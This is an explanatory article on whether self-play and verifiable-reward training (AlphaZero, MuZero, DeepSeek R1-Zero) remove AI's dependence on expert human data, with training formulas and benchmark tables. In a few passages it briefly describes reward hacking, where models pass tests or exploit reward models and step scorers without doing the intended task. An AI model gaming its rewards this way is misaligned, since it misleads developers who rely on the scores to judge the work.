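# Whether self-play and verifiable-reward training remove dependence on expert human data

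## What expert data is and where it enters training

Expert data is material that skilled people produce and AI systems learn from. Examples include a grandmaster's recorded games, a mathematician's written solutions, a lawyer's finished contracts and a doctor's marks on someone else's answer. For a long time, the usual way to build a system that could do skilled work was to gather as much of this material as possible and have the system copy it.

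Two results have led some researchers to conclude that AI no longer needs expert data. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, surpassed the best human players of chess and Go without studying their games. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since learned to solve hard mathematics and programming problems from a signal that shows only whether the answer was right. Others reply that a machine could check the result in both cases, but can't do so for a great deal of skilled work. AI companies still pay experts. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN an estimate of at least $17 billion for the industry that supplies these experts, and the head of one supplier, Mercor, told her that it pays its experts more than $1 million a day.

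### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model first learns to predict text. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Many rounds of this produce a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, most of it by human writers, and has had no reinforcement learning yet. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. A base model can continue almost any document, but it has no strong tendency to answer questions, since many pages that contain a question go on to something else.

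*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classic method for turning a base model into an assistant. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test. They wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user types), and the model learned to imitate those responses. The contractors also ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, a *reward model*, to predict those rankings.

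*Reinforcement learning* (RL) came last. In RL, a system tries things and receives a score, called the *reward*, for each try. The training program then adjusts the system to do more of what scored well. OpenAI trained the resulting model, InstructGPT, on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model now scored the outputs. Contractors who compared outputs preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By that measure, a fairly modest amount of human labelling had helped more than a hundredfold increase in size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives demonstrations, rankings and RL as the standard sequence, and adds that companies repeat it as new preference data arrive.

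Nothing in RL requires the score to come from people, even at one remove. It can come from a *verifier*, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct without a human looking at it. A proof checker is one: software that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. A test suite is another: it runs a program on a set of inputs and compares the results with the right ones. When a verifier supplies the reward for RL on a language model, the method is *verifiable-reward training*. The literature mostly uses a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The scheme there is as plain as it sounds, with a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. In the notation of *DéjàQ* (2026), training pushes up the value of

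$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta}(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer drawn from the model $\pi_{\theta}$, and $r$ is 1 or 0. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The reference is normally an earlier version of the same model, so whatever that version learned from human writing exerts some pull inside the formula itself. DeepSeek loosened the pull by replacing the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

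DeepSeek used this pattern to train R1-Zero, a model that went from text prediction straight to RL, with no imitation stage between. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and the program scored each one against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58 (leaving out a separate reward for layout), and the update makes answers like the right ones more probable. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who peer-reviewed DeepSeek's work, stressed in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method works only if the starting model is already a decent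 guesser. The model gets this ability from learning to predict text.

### Five inputs and one patient

People can supply a training process with five things: general text, expert traces, expert judgments, problems, and the verifier or environment that returns a result. They are easiest to tell apart in a single case, such as a patient who types, "I'm 58 and my chest has felt tight since this morning. Should I see someone?"

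The base model has already been trained on a lot of *general text* about the subject, such as cardiology textbooks, hospital leaflets and forum threads. Nobody wrote this text to train the model, but experts wrote some of it, a complication discussed below.

An *expert trace* is a record of an expert doing a task, which a model learns to imitate. For example, a doctor might write her own reply telling a patient to call an ambulance, not to drive, and to mention any breathlessness to the dispatcher.

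Alternatively, the model drafts two replies and the doctor only compares them. One urges emergency care in its first line, while the other lists a dozen possible causes and suggests booking an appointment. She ranks the first higher, which is an *expert judgment*, an assessment of someone else's output. She could also write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points, such as five for urging immediate care, two for asking about other symptoms, and minus three for announcing a diagnosis. A rubric is also a judgment, but the doctor makes it in advance, and another person or an AI judge (a language model that scores another model's output) applies it to each reply. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, uses rubrics whose criteria physicians wrote and weighted by importance, and *Rubricon* (2026) uses it for training experiments as well as for testing.

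The patient's message is also an input to training, called the *problem*. It contains no hint of the right answer, but someone had to invent it or take it from a real case, and that choice determines what the model practises on. "My chest feels tight" is harder and more useful than a textbook list of heart-attack symptoms, and it takes some clinical experience to know that patients talk like that.

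The hospital's later diagnosis is the closest thing in this example to a *verifier*. If the records show a heart attack, a program can compare the model's guess with the record and return 1 or 0. But this requires changing the task from advising the patient to diagnosing them. The patient asked whether to see someone, and the advice to go at once was good even if the tests find a strained muscle, so checking the diagnosis doesn't grade the reply itself. Developers can also build an *environment*, a simulated setting in which the model acts and sees what follows, such as a made-up patient who answers further questions. Building environments is now a specialized trade. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, released AgentEnv, its in-house framework for building them, in October 2026.

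One expert often supplies several of these inputs. Alice Chiao, the emergency physician whom Gold interviewed, bases questions on cases from her own career, phrases them as a patient or colleague might, and rewrites answers that seem misleading or unsafe. Experts at Mercor, the company she works with, also grade answers using a rubric they agree on with others in their field. Their work therefore supplies problems, traces and judgments. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* quotes a Mercor listing that offers psychiatry experts up to $350 an hour to design clinical scenarios and evaluate a model's outputs. So it is hard to tell from a company's spending on "expert data" which input it lacked.

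The chest-pain reply is an example of *open-ended work*, in which many different outputs are acceptable and no verifier decides between them. Fiction is a purer example. Ouyang and colleagues include a request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal among their typical prompts, and "generation", the broad category that covers such requests, made up 45.6% of the customer prompts they sorted. Comedy is another example. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon to write jokes and rubrics for one model, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the work was difficult because people disagree about what is funny.

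A verifier does not guarantee that the work is good, either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists database lookups and wins in games as verifiers alongside proof checkers and unit tests, and says their main advantage is that there is no learned reward model to fool. The remaining failure, by its account, is that an output can pass the check without being right, as when a program exploits a gap in its tests. This is *reward hacking*, earning the reward without doing the intended task.

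### Four claims inside one question

"AI no longer depends on expert data" can mean that developers have stopped using expert traces, or expert judgments, or problems and tests that experts wrote, or human text altogether. People switch between these meanings without noticing, though the evidence for each is quite different.

| Input | InstructGPT | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
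| General text | GPT-3's training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | the same |
| Traces | demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts | none | R1-Zero's own solutions, which annotators and a model rewrote, plus supervised data for other tasks |
| Judgments | rankings on about 33,000 prompts | none | ranked pairs from an AI judge, plus safe/unsafe labels |
| Problems | prompts from customers and contractors | questions in mathematics, code and logic | reasoning questions plus 66,000 general prompts |
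| Verifier | none | answer matching and test suites | the same, for reasoning tasks only |

R1-Zero is the main evidence for dropping human reasoning traces. DeepSeek deliberately skipped the imitation stage, hypothesizing that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. But according to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of people reasoning. DeepSeek credits this exposure with the model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions for RL to choose among. R1-Zero therefore still learned from human traces, though nobody had collected them for that purpose.

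The table's entries on judgments should be read with some care. R1-Zero used none because its answers could be checked by matching them to a known answer or running tests. The finished R1 model, which also had to write and chat, did learn from rankings. For helpfulness, DeepSeek produced these by having one of its earlier models compare each pair of replies four times and averaging the results, without physicians or editors taking part. But that earlier model had itself been trained with imitation and RL, so whether R1's helpfulness rankings were free of human judgment depends partly on whether one counts the earlier model's training.

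All three models used problems written by people. DeepSeek's mathematics set has 26,000 questions written by teachers and contest committees for exams and competitions, up to international olympiads. The set leaves out proofs because DeepSeek found it hard to determine whether they were correct. Verifiers can also depend on human work. For several thousand programming problems whose official tests were not public, a DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests, and the researchers discarded any that a known-correct submission failed. Those submissions presumably came from human contestants. To remove this human input too, a developer needs a system that sets its own problems. This is one form of *self-play*, RL in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself or setting problems for them.

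AlphaZero used no human text, and no language model in the table comes close to that. Hardly anyone in the dispute claims otherwise. It is also documented that R1-Zero was trained without collected traces, so most of the disagreement is about other points.

Most of the dispute is over whether developers can drop both expert traces and expert judgments. A company that drops only the traces still hires doctors to grade replies, and one that drops only the judgments still hires them to write replies for the model to copy. If it drops both, it is left with general text, problems and some automatic source of reward, and the question becomes which kinds of work have such a source.

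DeepSeek's researchers attribute R1-Zero's reasoning to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and they play down the role of large-scale human annotation. They say a dependable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing, so for those tasks they had people create training examples and ran RL for only a few hundred steps, because longer runs against a learned reward model made reward hacking more likely. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference rankings as the two dominant forms of supervision where no verifiable reward exists.

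The leading companies' disclosures fit this, although they give little detail. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work, but does not specify whether they wrote documents, graded them or set the tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers who select preferred outputs, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. Both companies evidently still find human input worth buying, but this does not show that they could not manage without it, since firms with their revenues would pay for even a small improvement.

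## The case from AlphaZero: passing experts without their examples

Between 2016 and 2020 DeepMind published four game-playing programs, each of which needed less human input than the one before. They are the best evidence that a system can surpass experts without imitating them. The first played Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. An expert trace in Go is the record of a game, so it is easy to tell whether a program learned from expert games.

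| Program | Published | Human play used in training | Rules supplied for looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | 30 million positions | yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | none | yes |
| AlphaZero | 2018 | none | yes |
| MuZero | 2020 | none | no |

### AlphaGo learned from people first

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, which makes roughly $10^{360}$ possible games. No computer can search them all, so a program has to consider only promising moves and judge positions without playing them out to the end. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained neural networks for both tasks. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, and a value network estimated who would win.

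AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate human players from 30 million positions on KGS, an online Go server. It then picked the human's move 57.0% of the time in positions it had not seen, while other groups had reached 44.4%. The researchers made a copy, had it play against earlier versions of itself, and trained it to win. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. The full program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

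AlphaGo searched better with a network trained to imitate human moves than with a copy that self-play had improved, even though the copy won when the two played each other. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. So in 2016 the human games still contributed something that self-play had not replaced.

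### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

When it announced AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind (2017) stressed that the program trained without human games, starting from completely random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the training loop in detail.

A single network with parameters $\theta$ takes a position $s$ and returns $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The output $p$ is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and $v$ is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The parameters start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

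Before each move the program runs a tree search, which means that it tries out 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds. Each try walks down the tree of possible positions, always taking the move with the highest $Q + U$. $Q$ is the average $v$ of the positions that earlier tries reached through that move, and $U$ is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention:

$$U(s,a) = c_{\mathrm{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

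$P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ counts how often the search has taken it, and $c_{\mathrm{puct}}$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as visits increase, so a move with a high $P$ that leads to bad positions is chosen less often. When the search reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

The visit counts then become a new list of probabilities, $\pi$, with $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the program favours the most visited move. The program plays a move drawn from $\pi$, does the same for the other side, and continues to the end of the game. The rules of Go then determine the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position from the game goes into storage with its $\pi$ and its $z$, and training adjusts the network to reduce

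$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows as $v$ differs more from the actual result, and the second grows as $p$ differs more from the move probabilities from the search. The last term keeps the parameters small, which discourages memorizing.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $v$ is 0.3, which slightly favors the player. The search finds that the third move wins some stones several turns later, and it gives the three moves 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 of its visits. The player still loses the game, so the value term is $(-1-0.3)^2 = 1.69$. The policy term is about 1.83, and it would have been 0.80, its minimum, if the network's probabilities had matched those shares. The update therefore raises the probability of the third move and lowers $v$, without any reference to what a person would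 have played.

The loop improves because $\pi$ is usually better than $p$. The network produces $p$ without searching, and $\pi$ is the result of refining $p$ with 1,600 simulations under the exact rules of the game. Training teaches the network to produce something like $\pi$ without searching, so the next search starts from better candidate moves and evaluations and produces a better $\pi$. Search still added a great deal at the end of training. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its highest-rated move directly and 5,185 when it searched first. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about 75% of games.

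A system that learns only from its own conclusions could become confident in wrong ones. The game result $z$ prevents this because the rules determine the winner regardless of what the network predicted. Early in training, finished games are the only reliable information available. The network presumably first learns to recognize won positions near the end of the game, and the search then carries that knowledge back to earlier moves.

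Self-play also avoids R1-Zero's trouble with questions it never answered correctly, because a game of Go under these rules always has a winner, even if both players move at random. Both sides use the same network, so the opponent is never far too strong or too weak.

This loop had some safeguards. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and had to win more than 55% of them to take over generating training games. The program also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move had some chance of being tried.

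AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11.

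### The comparison with a network trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master does not isolate the effect of starting from human games. Master used the same learning algorithm and began by imitating human games, but it also had hand-written features that Zero lacked.

In a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in KGS games, and used it with the same kind of search. This network played better at first, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Although it lost, the human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, it picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days and 51.3% for the larger self-taught network after 40 days.

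The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those professional games. Its mean squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network. (A sentence in the paper claims the opposite, but its own error figures are clear.)

This comparison has two weaknesses. KGS games are amateur games, so the losing network had imitated strong amateurs and not the best professionals. It also had much less data. If its data set was about the size of the 2016 one, it had about 30 million positions, while 4.9 million self-play games of 150 moves contain over 700 million. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether human moves are worse training data or there were just fewer of them. This matters little to an engineer who only wants the strongest player, because self-play can always produce more data. It matters more for the general claim that imitation has a ceiling.

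AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, including standard corner sequences, and later favoured variations that professionals had not known. It sometimes learned things in a strange order, such as learning ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up almost at once, only late in its training.

Silver and colleagues list what people still supplied: the rules, a scoring method suited to unfinished positions, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing. In language-model terms, DeepMind dropped expert traces and judgments but kept the environment and the verifier, which for Go are a short set of rules.

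### Chess, shogi and learning without the rulebook

A method that worked only for Go would support a narrow conclusion. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues therefore removed the parts that relied on Go's peculiarities. AlphaZero does not use board symmetry, allows for draws, and continually updates a single network instead of using the 55% test. All three games used the same settings, except for the exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the updates.

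In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the leading shogi (Japanese chess) program, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, but these short times depended on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generating games in parallel.

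In chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, an engine that evaluated positions using rules that strong players and programmers had written and tuned. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000. In the Go experiments, self-play had beaten a network that learned from human games, but not a program built on handwritten expert knowledge.

"General" describes AlphaZero's algorithm, not the trained program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game.

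AlphaZero still needs the rules during search to work out which position follows each move it considers. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaces the rules with a learned model. One part of the network turns the board or screen into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward for a possible action, and a third predicts move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. Training unrolls this model five steps ahead and corrects its predictions against what actually happened. The internal states don't have to resemble real board positions, as long as they lead to accurate predictions of moves, values and rewards.

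MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score of 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for the previous best system. MuZero planned without the rules, but it still needed the real game to respond to each move and provide the points scored or the final win or loss.

### Silver and Sutton's argument

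The step from games to AI in general comes from Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay of April 2025. David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of RL. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system that learns only from what people do, or from what people approve of, probably can't become superhuman in many important fields.
2. The human data that could still improve a strong system is nearly used up.
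3. Experience, the data a system generates by acting and observing what follows, improves as the system improves, so it has no such limit.
4. The world offers enough measurable consequences to serve as rewards outside games.
5. Therefore progress beyond human ability has to come mainly from experience.

Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had no part in AlphaGo Zero, supports the claim that imitation cannot surpass its source. He told Nautilus that with imitation "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans". This seems right about imitation alone, and Silver and Sutton limit their claim to that case. But AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master both began with human games and went on to beat the best humans. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of the main examples outside games in their essay, began with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated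 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Cases like these favour adding experience to human data, but they don't show that the human data should be left out.

Silver and Sutton argue that human approval also sets a ceiling. When an expert scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, they say, the system can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. This is plausible, but people can often recognize a good answer that they could not have produced, so a ceiling set by expert judgment should be higher than one set by expert examples. The game results don't show how much higher, because the researchers compared AlphaGo Zero with a system that had learned from human moves and never trained one on human ratings of moves.

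The essay offers no measurements for the claim that human data is running out. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compared human data to "a kind of fossil fuel" that had provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. He thus concedes that the shortcut worked. The comparison is a little misleading because training on a book doesn't destroy it, though text that would teach a strong model something new does run out. The argument depends less on human data running out than it seems to, because if imitation can't surpass its source, even an endless supply would not get a system past human ability.

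Experience is easy to generate in Go because simulated games need only computing time, and longer training with a larger network kept producing a stronger player. Experience is harder to get when actions take place in the physical world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs trials that can't be finished overnight.

Silver and Sutton's argument depends mostly on the claim that the world offers usable rewards. They admit that agents in the AlphaZero tradition never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They answer that measurable signals are everywhere, including costs, exam results, sales, health measurements and carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked for help with fitness, for example, a learned reward function would combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would be used to correct it over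 time.

Silver and Sutton would drop expert judgment but keep human reactions to results. They count a person's report that a cake was good as part of the system's experience, but they see an expert's rating of the recipe in advance as the prejudgment they want to replace. It is less clear what the reaction should be for the patient with the tight chest, since neither the later diagnosis nor the patient's satisfaction is enough to tell whether the advice was good.

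### A simulated world or the real one

Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company devoted to this approach. Fortune (2026) said he is known as one of RL's most dogmatic proponents. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest first funding round to date.

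The company's aim goes further than the 2025 essay. Silver wants a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, investors at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, promise "No pre-training. No imitation." They think such a system could rediscover language, science and mathematics for itself. AlphaProof would not qualify, because it used 100,000 human proofs. The four game programs don't test this aim either, since each learned within one small world whose rules people had already fixed, and none had to invent a language.

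According to Huang and Lin, the system will learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulated environment. Sutton, who has founded his own company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, disagrees with this part of the plan. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns is an approximation that it must keep updating. An agent trained in a simulator would learn the simulator's simplifications, and if it stopped learning after training, it could not correct them.

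AlphaZero's success doesn't answer this objection, because a simulated game of Go is the same as a real one. MuZero is more informative because it planned with a learned model. In Go, the learned model did as well as the exact rules, even in searches about 100 times longer than those in training. In Atari games, extra search helped much less, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulated continuations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason. This is weak evidence, since Atari games may also just need less lookahead than Go. But it is what we would expect if Sutton is right, and Atari games are far simpler than hospitals or markets.

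Silver and Sutton may be closer than their companies' plans suggest. They warned in their joint essay that a strong agent soon outgrows any static method of producing synthetic data, but Silver can reply that self-play is not static, because the opponent improves with the player. They also accepted a materials simulator as a source of reward. But a better opponent does not correct errors in the simulation. Someone has to build the simulation and find its errors, which in chemistry or medicine would take expert knowledge, so the dependence on experts would return in the design of the environment. Sutton's agents would avoid this by learning directly from the world, but only as fast as the world responds.

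## The case from reasoning models: rewards for checked answers instead of worked solutions

A language model can't start from random moves as AlphaGo Zero did, because random words almost never form a correct solution that a verifier could reward. DeepSeek therefore started R1-Zero from a base model and left out only the worked solutions. It first described the model in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature* that September. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025) quotes an AI researcher who said the model had already been "quite influential" among AI researchers.

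### How R1-Zero learned from checked answers

DeepSeek needed problems whose answers a program could check. Besides the 26,000 mathematics questions, it collected 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 15,000 logic puzzles and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them in chemistry. To make checking easy, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer to each mathematics question in a box, while science questions only required it to pick a letter.

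*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the run. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and DeepSeek deliberately gave no advice on how to reason. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for following this format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The run used 512 chips for a little over eight days. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, excluding the base model.

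The update rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), starts from each attempt's weight $A_i$, its reward relative to the group. If one of four attempts is correct, its weight is +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, as before. Training then pushes up

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

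Here $G$ is the number of attempts, four in the example, and $\rho_i$ measures how much more probable attempt $o_i$ at question $q$ has become since the model wrote it. The last term penalizes drift from the reference model. Raising $\rho$ for the correct attempt increases the total, and so does lowering it for the wrong ones. The clip limits these gains. If $\epsilon$ were 0.2, raising the correct attempt's probability by more than 20% would bring no further gain, so one lucky batch can't change the model very much.

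Rare successes count for more. If only one attempt in 16 is right, its weight is +3.87, and each wrong one gets just −0.26.

The rule gives one weight to a whole attempt, including its false starts. An attempt that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets the same +1.73 as a sound one. Pure luck should average out over many attempts, but a bad method that often reaches the right answer will not. DeepSeek tried using a learned model to score individual steps, but abandoned this because it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and because the model being trained would inevitably learn to exploit the scorer.

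DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo more closely, with a tree search over pieces of an answer, but that didn't scale either. There are far more ways to continue a text than a chess game, and the researchers struggled to train a network to estimate how promising a half-written answer was. So R1-Zero has no counterpart to the search that gave AlphaGo Zero better moves to learn from, and it improves only by doing more of what already worked occasionally.

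### How far the scores rose

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero scored 15.6% on the 2024 problems at the start of training. DeepSeek reported a final score of 71.0% in the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* and 77.9% in *Nature*.

The gap probably comes from DeepSeek re-scoring the same model rather than training it further. The two accounts match to the decimal on another mathematics test, on two programming tests, and on the AIME score when the model takes a majority vote over many attempts (86.7%). Only the plain AIME score and the score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, differ. For the later figures on these two tests, DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question, while the AIME curve in the first version averages 16. Extra attempts make an average more precise but would rarely shift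 it by seven points, so something else in the scoring may have changed too. By either figure, the AIME score rose more than fourfold.

Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the rise. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematics texts that overlapped with test questions, though it acknowledges that paraphrases could have survived. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad newer than the base model's training text.

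DeepSeek had already built an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model by imitation followed by RL. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME and 43.2% on the Chinese olympiad, about half the scores of the model trained without worked solutions. This is not quite a fair test of worked solutions, because DeepSeek didn't design V3 to reason at length. A stronger baseline would be a model trained to imitate a large set of expert solutions written out in full, including checks and dead ends.

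Worked solutions are scarce, which is part of DeepSeek's argument. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek points out that people's written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that produced them. R1-Zero came to write out both, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and surged after about step 8,000, which DeepSeek presents as a sudden insight by the model. However, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200 and reports that scores and lengths jumped at that point, so the longer limit may explain some of the apparent insight.

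Another worry is that R1-Zero learned to reason from other AI systems. DeepSeek noticed that the base model's web text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether this mattered, it ran the same kind of training on a small mathematics model that predated OpenAI's first reasoning model. The small model reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for a version tuned in the ordinary way. The method therefore works without such text, although less well in a model of that size. Some of DeepSeek's early trials with small base models produced no meaningful gain. There is a separate dispute about whether the larger models already had the skill and RL only made it more reliable.

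### The human data that came back in R1

R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument and was poor at general conversation. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, starting again from the base model.

DeepSeek first made a small set of readable solutions. R1-Zero wrote solutions to a few thousand problems, and a program kept those with correct answers and a tidy format. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the results. The motive was mostly commercial, since users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking aloud. DeepSeek warns that because this style was engineered, it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

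After a round of RL on checked answers, DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 supervised examples. The partly trained R1 had written about 600,000 of these as solutions, each of which had passed a check against a known answer. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and some software work. DeepSeek took many of these from V3's training data, and annotators verified the reasoning that a model had added to them. So the human contribution went mainly to tasks that the verifiers didn't cover. A final round of RL used both checked answers and learned reward models.

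| Test (score in %) | V3 | R1-Zero | Base + readable set | + first RL | Base + 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 43.2 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

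Imitation is very efficient once there are good solutions to imitate. The base model went from 15.6% to 59.0% on AIME by copying a few thousand tidied solutions, and copying the 800,000 examples brought it level with R1-Zero. DeepSeek found the same with a smaller model of 32 billion parameters, which reached 47.0% through RL alone and 72.6% by copying R1's output. But RL had produced the solutions that these models copied, so worked solutions remain useful for training, though people are no longer the only possible source of them.

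R1-Zero did badly in the bottom two rows. It followed instructions worse than the base model it was trained from, which scored 58.6%. The additional data and rewards fixed this, but R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and GPQA. AlpacaEval's grader is a language model, so that row reflects an AI judge's preferences. Human voters on the Chatbot Arena website, who compare anonymous answers, also put R1 in joint first place in January 2025, after the site adjusted for style.

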